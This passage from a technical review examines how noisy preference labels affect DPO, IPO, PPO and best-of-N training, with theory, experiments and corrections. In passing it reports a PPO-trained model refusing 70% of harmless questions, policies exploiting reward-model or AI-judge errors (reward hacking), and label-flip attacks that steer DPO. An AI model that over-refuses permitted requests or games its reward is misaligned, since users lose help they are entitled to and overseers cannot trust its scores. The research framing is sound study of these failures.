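The log-ratio gap h is the margin divided by β. If a pair has one label, its loss is log(1 + exp(−βh)). For any positive β, this loss keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum at a finite gap. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.69 at h = 0, 0.31 at h = 10 and 0.02 at h = 40. At h = 40, the policy's odds of writing the winner instead of the loser are e^40 times the reference model's. A larger β makes the loss flatten at a smaller gap, so with β = 0.5 it reaches 0.02 at h = 8.

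Repeated labels that disagree do create a minimum. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour one response, the average loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.7, which gives

h = log(0.7/0.3) / β = 0.85/β

If 70% of labels favor one response over another, DPO fits a gap of ln(0.7/0.3)/β between the two responses' log-probability ratios to the reference model. That gap is 8.5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.7 nats at β = 0.5. DPO fits the same gap whether people really are split 70 to 30 or are split 90 to 10 and a quarter of the labels have been flipped.

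*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that a small sample of labels can hide disagreement. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about 51% of the time. DPO's optimal policy for those three labels then never produces the other response, however strong the KL penalty β is. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the problem is common.

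"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that training a separate reward model may reduce overfitting to the preference labels. A reward model would also need infinite score gaps to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but in practice it underfits, partly because researchers regularise it. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model when the policy trains on them. DPO loses this protection because it trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

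Even a finite gap doesn't determine the KL divergence K, because the loss constrains only the ratio between two responses. Suppose labellers of the beach post compare only the vague summary with the fair one, and 70% prefer the fair one. At β = 1, both of these policies have the lowest possible DPO loss:

| Policy | Vague | Fair | Good (never labelled) | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the third summary alone | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
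| Nearly always writes the third summary | 0.0046 | 0.0054 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The third summary happens to be the good one here, but the loss would be the same if it were gibberish.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler case, in which two labels on the same pair contradict each other, as noisy labels often do. The loss is then lowest when the policy leaves the ratio between the two responses' probabilities unchanged. A policy can do this while putting almost all its probability on a third response that no labeller has seen.

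They also showed that this can happen without noise. They trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three demonstrations and then on one preference between two of the paths. During preference training, probability often moved to a few paths that were in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pair. This happened with DPO and two related losses, and at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although repeated DPO runs differed a lot.

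In theory, the remedy is data that covers the likely responses of every policy DPO might learn. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that DPO's guarantees depend on this coverage. Their method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that these policies agree on. Its guarantee, proved for a simplified setting, requires the data to cover only one good policy.

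### IPO's fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β × K. A probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous preferences can't justify an infinite gap. The loss on a pair becomes

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

One label now has its minimum at h = 0.5/β, or 5 nats at β = 0.1. If a share p' of repeated labels favours one response, the best gap is (2p' − 1)/(2β). The two losses compare as follows:

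| Share of labels favouring one response | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85/β | 0.20/β |
| 90% | 2.20/β | 0.40/β |
| 100%, or a single label | No limit | 0.50/β |

Random flips also have a simpler effect on IPO. A flip rate of ε multiplies 2p' − 1 by 1 − 2ε, so with unlimited data every gap shrinks by the same factor. Multiplying β by 1 − 2ε would cancel the effect. No single change to β would exactly cancel it for DPO, because flips shrink DPO's large gaps more than its small ones.

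When each pair has only one label, IPO's fixed target gives every pair the same margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that this exaggerates small differences in quality and understates large ones. A near-tie that a labeller decided arbitrarily gets the same target as an obvious choice. IPO also doesn't fix the problem of unlabelled responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses in a pair, but not how far either one's probability moves from the reference model's.

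### How win rate falls as noise increases

In 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how label noise affects DPO on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as an AI assistant. The policy was the 770-million-parameter T5-Large. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human preferences. They then generated eight responses to each prompt with the reference model and grouped the responses at random into four pairs.

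They labelled the pairs with the gold model and added random flips, Bradley–Terry noise or Gaussian error. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points. After DPO training at β = 0.5, they counted how often the gold model scored the policy's response above the reference model's. They repeated each run 5 to 10 times with different random seeds.

Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped. With completely random labels, it fell below 50%, so training made the model slightly worse.

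Shrinking reward gaps can account for most of this pattern. Suppose gold rewards are normally distributed and DPO on clean labels raises the average by four standard deviations. If flips multiply that gain by 1 − 2ε, the win rates are:

| Flip rate | Gain (standard deviations) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 99% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 96% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 87% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 71% |
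| 50% | 0 | 50% |

The gain falls steadily as noise increases, but the win rate barely changes at first because the policy was winning almost every comparison by a wide margin. A win rate can therefore make moderate noise look less harmful than it is. The calculation doesn't explain why the win rate is below 50% with random labels, which is probably due to damage from training on meaningless differences.

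Raising β did not make the policy more robust to noise, and with random flips or Bradley–Terry noise it sometimes lowered the win rate for summaries. This also fits the shrinkage explanation, since noise already keeps the policy closer to the reference model and a larger β pulls it closer still. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly hurt performance.

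The kind of noise made no significant difference at the same overall rate. But in all three kinds, the better response wins most comparisons whenever the rate is below one half. None of them includes a bias shared across labellers, such as a preference for long answers, so the experiment doesn't show how that kind of bias affects DPO.

When Gao, Alon and Metzler tried to remove bad labels, the results depended on the kind of noise. They used the gold reward gap to calculate the confidence in each preference and dropped pairs below a threshold. An 80% threshold removed more than half the data but consistently improved the win rate under Bradley–Terry noise and Gaussian error, where most mistakes fall on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A 99% threshold removed too much data and lowered the win rate for every kind of noise.

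These filtering results are optimistic because they rely on the gold reward, which nobody has in practice. An engineer would have to estimate confidence with a model trained on the same noisy labels. The policy was also small by current standards. The researchers expected similar results for PPO but did not test this.

### Overoptimisation on human labels

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO without adding label noise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each size, they used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is 1 − m when the margin m is below 1 and zero otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 new posts.

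With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as K increased. In runs with a small β, it often peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then declined while K continued to grow. The policy had not yet seen most of the pairs, so repeated passes over the same labels can't explain the decline. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints, so the real peak could have come earlier or later.

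A smaller β led to a larger K by the end of training. This is compatible with a loss that has no finite minimum, because training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. How far the policy drifts by then depends on β, the loss, the size of the model and the length of training. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately. IPO generally drifted less than DPO, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation.

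The reward–KL formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to PPO also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in √K fits about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for that particular formula. With 256 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 points.

A larger β, which means a smaller KL budget, didn't prevent the policy from favouring longer responses. The researchers measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward and found a stronger relationship in smaller models and, at every model size, in runs with a smaller KL budget. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length. Penalising length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline in win rate.

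The researchers also could not tell from the training loss when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was closely related to win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but this relationship disappeared when they compared policies of the same size. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the corresponding theoretical point that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

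The probability of the preferred responses often falls during training too, but more slowly than that of the rejected ones. In these experiments, the win rate improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further.

Label noise may have contributed to the overoptimisation, because human comparisons of these summaries contain many errors. But the study didn't vary the error rate, so it can't show how much of the decline came from wrong labels. The tree experiment also shows that one correct preference can be enough to shift probability to unseen responses.

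### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li (2025) prove that DPO can rank new pairs correctly despite many flipped labels if training stops early enough. Their proof, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also covers IPO and SLiC. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

The simplified model has two groups of prompts and two possible one-token answers, one correct for each group. The language model represents each prompt as a vector of d numbers, and all the vectors have the same magnitude. Each group's vectors cluster around a central direction with concentration γ, and the two central directions are well separated. Training adjusts the language model's final layer on N examples, and each example's label is flipped with probability ε.

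Early in training, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the first updates depend on a nearly equal-weighted average of the examples, with each label determining which answer its example favors. Random label flips multiply the expected value of this average by 1 − 2ε but don't change its direction. Random variation in the examples can still point the average in the wrong direction, but that variation shrinks as N grows.

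The guarantee applies when the flip rate is below one half by a safety margin proportional to

((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

With high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is then at most a constant times

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

With d = 512 and γ = 1, the exponent is −34, so the error is practically zero. With γ = 1/8, the exponent is only −0.75, so the result is almost uninformative. The number of examples needed also grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same dependence on the flip rate as for a reward model.

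The guarantee covers a training time proportional to 1/β². Margins grow at a rate proportional to β², so the guarantee holds until they reach roughly the same size for any β. It doesn't cover later training, when a policy can fit individual wrong labels.

At a flip rate of 50%, the expected error is one half, and near that point it changes almost linearly with the flip rate. For well-separated groups, accuracy should therefore stay nearly flat at first and then fall steeply. Im and Li found this pattern in simulations with 512-dimensional vectors, averaged over 100 runs. The model tolerated more flips with tighter clusters and with more examples.

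They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two datasets of statements about an AI's character. The first dataset was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the second was about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents who can't communicate. The average vectors for the two answers were 5.1 units apart in the first dataset and 18.3 in the second. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the second dataset held up until a higher flip rate.

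Models that separated the answers more also tolerated noise better. An instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model separated the answers most and tolerated noise best, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a method designed for noise.

These tests support the idea that clear distinctions make DPO robust, but they are much easier than open-ended writing. The answers were at most a few tokens long, and two datasets can differ in many ways besides separation. The guarantee also concerns ranking accuracy, which was a poor indicator of the quality of generated summaries in Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments. A policy could rank every new pair correctly and still write bad responses that don't appear in any of those pairs.

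### Later tests and fresh samples

More recent experiments confirm that moderate noise makes DPO somewhat less accurate. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), flipping 20% of the labels in two public datasets reduced accuracy on test pairs from 64% to 58% on HH-RLHF and from 68% to 64% on SHP.

The original labels in these datasets also contain errors, which makes the drops harder to interpret. Suppose 25% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong at random. Flipping 20% of the labels would then raise the error rate to 35%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes. If the test labels had the same 25% error rate, the true accuracy would have fallen from 78% to 66%, twice the measured drop.

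Xu and colleagues tested label flips whose probability varied from pair to pair. Across several models and two datasets, performance fell fastest for DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference model. The decline was steeper on a version of HH-RLHF with large differences between the preferred and rejected responses than on UltraFeedback. This need not contradict Im and Li's finding that clearer distinctions help, because accuracy on the clean version of HH-RLHF started much higher and so had further to fall before reaching 50%.

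In October 2026, Luo and colleagues also found that DPO's quality fell steadily as they raised the share of flipped labels in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 30%. A version of DPO that corrected suspicious labels did better on the flipped data than standard DPO did on the original data, possibly because the original labels also contained mistakes.

Many engineers now run DPO in rounds, using the current policy to generate new responses for each round. This addresses a gap in the loss, which only covers responses in the labelled pairs. If the policy starts generating a third, unlabelled summary of the beach post, that summary appears in the next set of pairs, and a labeller can reject it. Shi and colleagues found that choosing the new pairs carefully improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

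Their theory also shows that better sampling can make DPO converge much faster. With pairs drawn uniformly, the error in the implicit reward gaps shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, and after ten steps it is at most 0.005 for rewards between 0 and 1. With their improved sampling, the error roughly squares at each step once it is small. The theory allows random gradient errors only if they average out to zero. The errors from flipped labels don't, so better sampling only gets the policy to the shrunken gaps faster.

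*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise argues that new rounds provide new prompts and responses, but the preference labels are still noisy. How much a new round helps depends on who supplies the labels. When different people label similar responses across rounds, their independent mistakes partly cancel out. A single AI judge may make the same mistake in every round, and a policy that keeps generating new responses can learn to exploit that mistake, much as PPO exploits a faulty reward model.

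## Which method holds up best in direct comparisons?

The available comparisons don't show that PPO, DPO or best-of-N is the most robust to noisy labels. A search found only one study that ran all three on labels with the same injected noise, and it found little difference between them. PPO beat DPO in two 2024 comparisons on ordinary preference labels, but neither varied the noise. Theory gives some reason to expect noise to hurt DPO more when labels are scarce or cover few kinds of response.

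### What a fair test would hold fixed

A method can score highest on noisy labels without being the most robust. Suppose method A wins 70% of comparisons after training on clean labels and 60% when a quarter of the labels are flipped, while method B wins 60% and 58%. A is still the better choice, but it lost 10 points to the noise and B lost 2. Testing robustness requires training every method on both clean and noisy labels, ideally at several flip rates and with a bias that labelers share as well as random flips.

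All methods should start from the same reference model and learn from the same pairs, with the same labels flipped. Each should also get the same number of trusted judgements for choosing its settings, because the best N, KL weight β and stopping time all depend on how noisy the labels are. If a researcher tries ten settings for PPO and one for DPO, the result partly reflects the extra tuning.

Repeated runs matter most for PPO. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness with three random seeds per method. They compared the weight changes between seeds by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.998 for DPO and 0.925 for PPO. They also trained models on the same labels reversed and subtracted those models' weights from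 the originals', which isolates the part of the change that depends on which response the labels favour. For that part, the similarity was 0.999 for DPO but only 0.257 for PPO. PPO may therefore have made mostly the same changes whichever response the labels favoured. Liang and colleagues suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward, but they didn't test this by adding noise, and the variation could also arise because PPO trains on different sampled text in every run.

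Compute is hard to equalise because the methods use it at different times. In the same study, two reward-based methods took 19 and 31 hours to train on eight H100 processors, and two DPO-based methods took about an hour each. Best-of-N's extra sampling takes little compute for a few thousand prompts but a lot for a public chatbot.

Drift is even harder to compare. Researchers can estimate the KL divergence K for all three methods by sampling from the finished procedure at the temperature people will use, since lowering the temperature makes likely tokens likelier and so changes K. But PPO can increase K through changes that don't affect reward, so equal K doesn't mean equal optimisation. Plotting gold reward against K for each method would be more informative, because it would show how high each curve peaks and how quickly it falls afterwards.

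### All three methods with 25% of labels flipped

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closest to such a test. Its reference model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions. The model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and 13 simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models, chose between them. The researchers then replaced half of the choices with coin tosses, which reverses about 25% of them. The resulting labels were noisier than human ones. A single label disagreed with the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels.

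They ran all the same methods except DPO on human labels. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. Simulated annotators without the coin tosses judged the responses for the first column, and people judged them for the second.

| Method | Trained on simulated labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
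| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the first column doesn't distinguish between the three methods. The paper's text ranks PPO first and best-of-N second, although its table shows DPO level with PPO.

The comparison also falls short of the fair test in several ways. PPO was trained on 20,000 extra unlabelled instructions that DPO didn't use. Dubois and colleagues tuned PPO's KL weight and stopped training near its peak, but describe only one DPO run, at β = 0.1. They estimate that the best N is about 16, so best-of-1,024 may be past its peak, though with human labels they report about 51% for both values of N. They didn't match KL divergence across the methods, and they sampled from PPO at a lower temperature than for best-of-N.

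The study offers one hint that noise harms best-of-N at a large N more than it harms PPO stopped at a good point. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, with no random noise added, best-of-1,024 far outperformed PPO and neither method overoptimised. With human labels or noisy simulated ones, both overoptimised and best-of-1,024 lost its lead. But the judge changed along with the labels, and a smaller N might have kept best-of-N ahead.

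Dubois and colleagues varied the flip rate only for best-of-N. They tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest at which the win rate fell at large N. Label flips caused most of the overoptimisation, and the variety of annotators added a little. Similarly, Coste and colleagues found that best-of-N and PPO both overoptimised sooner with 25% of labels flipped.

The simulated win rates may also overstate how good the trained models are. When people judged the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels, it beat Davinci003 only 43% of the time, about the same as the reference model. A PPO model trained on the cleaner GPT-4 labels won 50%. The 10-point gain in the first column of the table disappeared with human judges, and PPO and DPO might not have tied with human judges either.

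Later work has mostly studied noise within one family of methods. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains every method on the same corrupted data, at flip rates from 5% to 30%, but compares only methods that learn directly from preference pairs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that, on a planning task, DPO's win rate against the language model PaLM 2-L fell from 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped to 79.6% with 30% flipped. That drop is small, but it can't be used to rank DPO against PPO or best-of-N without their results on the same task.

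### DPO against PPO without added noise

The first comparison favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. The preference labels always matched the classifier's scores, so they contained no noise. They did 22 runs across several methods, including DPO with four values of β and PPO with four KL targets from 3 to 12 nats. They measured gold reward and K after every 100 training steps, and DPO had the highest reward at every K.

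DPO also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own score. That version had no reward-model errors to exploit, so its lower reward must have come from PPO's optimisation, perhaps from drift unrelated to sentiment. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can use KL divergence efficiently on a small, clean task, but it provides no evidence about noisy labels.

Their other two tasks used human labels, which contain natural errors. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, DPO beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. DPO's best result also beat best-of-N's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. People preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 54% when it was asked which summary was more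 concise and 47% when it wasn't, so the choice of prompt changed the winner.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or slightly beat best-of-128. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the untuned base model. The result therefore provides very little evidence about PPO itself.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. PPO averaged 0.718 and DPO 0.611. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's response won on 42% of prompts, DPO's won on 30%, and the rest were ties.

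They credit three changes to PPO: rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. These changes made a big difference in programming. On the easiest problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before PPO, 18.0% after basic PPO and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. The changes hardly mattered in dialogue, where basic PPO already scored 0.706, well above DPO, so careful tuning can't explain PPO's lead there.

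The programming results also have little to do with noisy labels, because PPO's reward came from running the programs against tests. On the harder CodeContests problems, PPO raised the share solved from the starting model's 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code. DPO had trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so its labels were nearly perfect too. Its failure must have another cause, such as learning from programs unlike its own.

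*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO and DPO on the same preference data, with at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. PPO did better on every dataset. Its average advantage was 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but it did 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. On a dataset built from StackExchange, PPO improved on the starting model and DPO didn't. The differences are modest, and someone who cares most about truthfulness might reasonably choose DPO.

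A worse policy can also get a higher reward score. Liang and colleagues built helpful and harmless versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by adding up weight changes from either PPO or DPO training. The PPO version got higher reward scores for both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), but it refused 70% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for the DPO version.

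### Fresh responses against a fixed dataset

PPO trains a model on its own current responses, while ordinary DPO trains it on a fixed set of preference pairs, so part of PPO's advantage may come from fresh data rather than from the separate reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested this by running DPO in rounds and using a reward model to label the new responses in each round.

On HH-RLHF, this raised DPO's score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap to PPO. They also ran a series of experiments on SafeRLHF, where people had labelled responses for both safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness is measured relative to a public model trained on the same dataset:

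| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, general reference model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, reference model tuned on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO, general reference model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, reference model tuned on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
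| DPO in rounds, after the first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO in rounds, after the fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO's safety rate varied from 55% to nearly 100% depending on the reference model and the preference pairs used for training, while PPO's barely changed. Xu, Fu and colleagues describe some of the pairs removed from the training data as noisy. However, a pair of unsafe responses can be labeled correctly and still train a DPO model to make one of them more likely relative to the other. The table therefore shows that DPO is sensitive to which responses the data contains, which is different from being sensitive to wrong labels.

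DPO in rounds uses fresh pairs and also takes its labels from a reward model that has averaged over many human choices, so either change could explain the improvement. Researchers could separate the two effects by having people label the fresh pairs or having the reward model relabel the old ones. The search found no study that compared fresh and fixed data under label noise at matched KL divergence.

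### Why the verdicts differ

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute most of the disagreement to the quality of the reward model. They point out that the sentiment experiment used a reward model trained from GPT-2 Large for only three passes over the data, and that PPO won in later studies with better reward models or exact test results. Reward model quality probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because PPO also lost the sentiment comparison when it had the true reward.

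The source of the preference pairs is another likely cause. Rafailov and colleagues tuned a model similar to the one that produced the Reddit pairs, and for dialogue they first fine-tuned their model on the preferred responses. Both choices keep DPO's training data close to what the policy would generate. DPO did worst with the SafeRLHF experiment's general reference model, which had been trained on an unrelated set of instructions.

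The studies also measured different things. The sentiment experiment compared reward at equal K, which puts PPO at a disadvantage if some of its drift is irrelevant. The later studies compared finished models regardless of K, and most relied on judges that favored long answers. In AlpacaFarm, answers averaged 278 characters for the reference model and 638 for a PPO model trained on simulated labels, and both people and simulated annotators preferred the longer response more than 60% of the time. If the people who label the training data share a bias with the judge, the method that learns the bias best will appear the most robust.

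### When a separate reward model should help

Shi, Song and colleagues work out which approach is better when data is unlimited but a network can't represent the right answer. They measure success by the usual objective, true reward minus β × K, and assume that training finds the best available solution. Reward-based training here means fitting a reward model and then finding the best policy for it, a step that PPO approximates.

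| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | Reward-based training at least as good | Either can win |

The beach post shows how reward-based training can win. Suppose the good summary is worth 10 instead of 2, and the policy is too simple to tell the fair and good summaries apart, so it can only raise both probabilities by the same factor. The reference model writes the fair one three times as often as the good one, so their average value is 3.25. With β = 1, the best such policy writes one or the other 95% of the time.

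DPO doesn't find that solution, because it learns from how often a summary wins. The fair summary beats the vague one 73% of the time, and the good one beats it almost always. If the pairs come from the reference model, the fair and good summaries together win 80% of their comparisons with the vague one. That corresponds to an advantage of only 1.38 points, so the DPO-trained model writes one of the two 73% of the time. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't reflect how valuable the good summary is. Reward-based training uses the full value, provided that its reward model is accurate.

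If the limitation is in the reward model instead, DPO does better. When the reward model can't distinguish the fair summaries from the good ones, a policy trained on its scores doesn't learn the difference either, whereas DPO can learn it directly from the labels.

Shi, Song and colleagues tested both cases with GPT-2 Large on safety preferences, using three random seeds. When they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied the gold reward, reward-based training beat DPO trained on fresh samples. When they let the reward model train only its last block and output layer, DPO won. According to their proofs, fresh samples can't make up for a policy that is too limited, but they can put DPO ahead when both networks have the same limitation.

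Limited data favours the reward model for a different reason. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas DPO has to express the same preferences through the probability of each token. Even the probability of a summary's first word must reflect how good the likely continuations are. The policy therefore depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the reward, so a simple reward based on a few features of the text can require a complicated policy.

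To show this, Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With M labels, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the squared errors in the fitted reward differences are:

reward model: k × log d / M

DPO: d / M

If d is 1,000 and k is 50, k × log d is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many labels for the same error. The reward model's advantage depends on an estimator that searches for the best k features, which is usually too slow in practice. For a faster estimator, the guarantee is only √(k × log d / M). DPO's lower limit on error, d/M, applies once M is around d² or more, and the faster estimator's guarantee is worse than d/M in that range. The proof therefore doesn't show that a practical reward model has an advantage.

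The experiments support this more directly. With 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and its advantage was larger when there were fewer pairs. Flipped labels also reduce the information in a dataset, so noise would probably widen the reward model's advantage. Shi, Song and colleagues didn't add flips to test this. A better reward model can also still lead to a worse policy if PPO exploits its remaining errors.

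### Random flips and corrupted labels in the theory

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, put noise directly into the bounds for both approaches. They consider random flips at a known rate ε, followed by an adversary who looks at the data and sets a share α of the labels to whatever they like. They assume that the true reward, or the log probabilities of the policy up to normalisation, is a weighted sum of d known features. Leaving out constants and factors that depend on the size of the rewards, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

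√κ × c × (√(d/M) + √α), where c = 1/(1 − 2ε)

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of labels M grows, and it depends on the flip rate in the same way as Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. The second term doesn't shrink as M grows if the adversary still controls the same share of the data. With α at 1%, √α is 0.1, and randomly flipping 25% of the labels doubles the effect of √α.

That doubling occurs because the algorithm undoes the shrinkage from the flips by multiplying every label by c, including those the adversary has set. If the adversary acts before the random flips instead, the second term loses its factor of c. The worse case is more realistic, because labellers make their mistakes first and anyone tampering with the stored data would do so later.

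Noise enters the bounds for reward-based training and DPO in the same way. The bounds differ mainly in κ, which measures how poorly the labelled pairs cover the features that matter. For reward-based training, κ depends only on the target policy and a chosen comparison policy. For DPO, it depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. If κ is 4 for reward-based training and 25 for DPO, the same noise has 2.5 times as large an effect on DPO's bound. These are upper bounds, so DPO's actual loss may be smaller.

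Zhou and colleagues prove the better guarantee for an algorithm that scores each policy by the least favourable reward function compatible with the data. Ordinary PPO uses a single reward model, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. The worst-case ensemble score that Coste and colleagues tested is closer to Zhou's algorithm, and it reduced PPO's overoptimisation in their experiments with 25% of labels flipped.

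Deliberately corrupted labels are more dangerous than the same number of random errors because they can all bias training in the same direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse to steer DPO towards a particular policy. PPO and best-of-N are also exposed to this tampering because their reward models learn from the same labels with a similar loss.

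### The three methods side by side

The last row gives the most informative test of each method under injected noise. These tests used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Best-of-N | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where noise enters | The reward model's ranking of the N samples | The reward model's scores, which training acts on in every round | The policy's weights, through the loss on each pair |
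| What controls drift | N | The KL penalty, the clip and the stopping time | β, but only indirectly, along with the learning rate and length of training |
| How failure shows | Judged quality falls as N grows, because rare, overrated responses win | Proxy reward rises while answers become repetitive, evasive or wrong | Judged quality falls with little warning from the loss, and probability can move to responses nobody labelled |
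| Best evidence under noise | Dubois and colleagues: quality fell at large N with 25% of labels flipped, but not with 17.5% | Coste and colleagues: with 25% flipped and one reward model, a KL penalty strong enough to stop overoptimisation greatly lowered gold reward | Gao, Alon and Metzler: win rate fell slowly up to 30% noise and steeply above 40% |

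## Which corrections for noisy labels work?

Removing doubtful pairs before training has the best support on real preference data. Changing the loss often works well when researchers deliberately flip labels, but much of the benefit disappears on the original labels. No loss tested so far corrects a bias that labellers share, such as a preference for long answers.

The easiest correction is to lower the KL weight β. Randomly flipped labels shrink the fitted reward gaps, and a lower β can widen them again, but it can't restore the information lost to the flips. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) lowered β on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and DPO still fell short of DPO trained on clean labels.

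### Two losses for a known flip rate

Write L(w,l) for the DPO loss when the label records w as the winner, and L(l,w) for the loss with the two responses swapped. Two corrections combine these losses using an assumed flip rate ε:

label-smoothed DPO: (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w)

robust DPO: [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing and robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, both combine the DPO loss on the given label with the loss on the flipped label. Label smoothing adds the flipped-label loss, while robust DPO subtracts it. At a flip rate of ε = 0.25, the weights on the two losses are 0.75 and 0.25 for label smoothing, and 1.5 and −0.5 for robust DPO.

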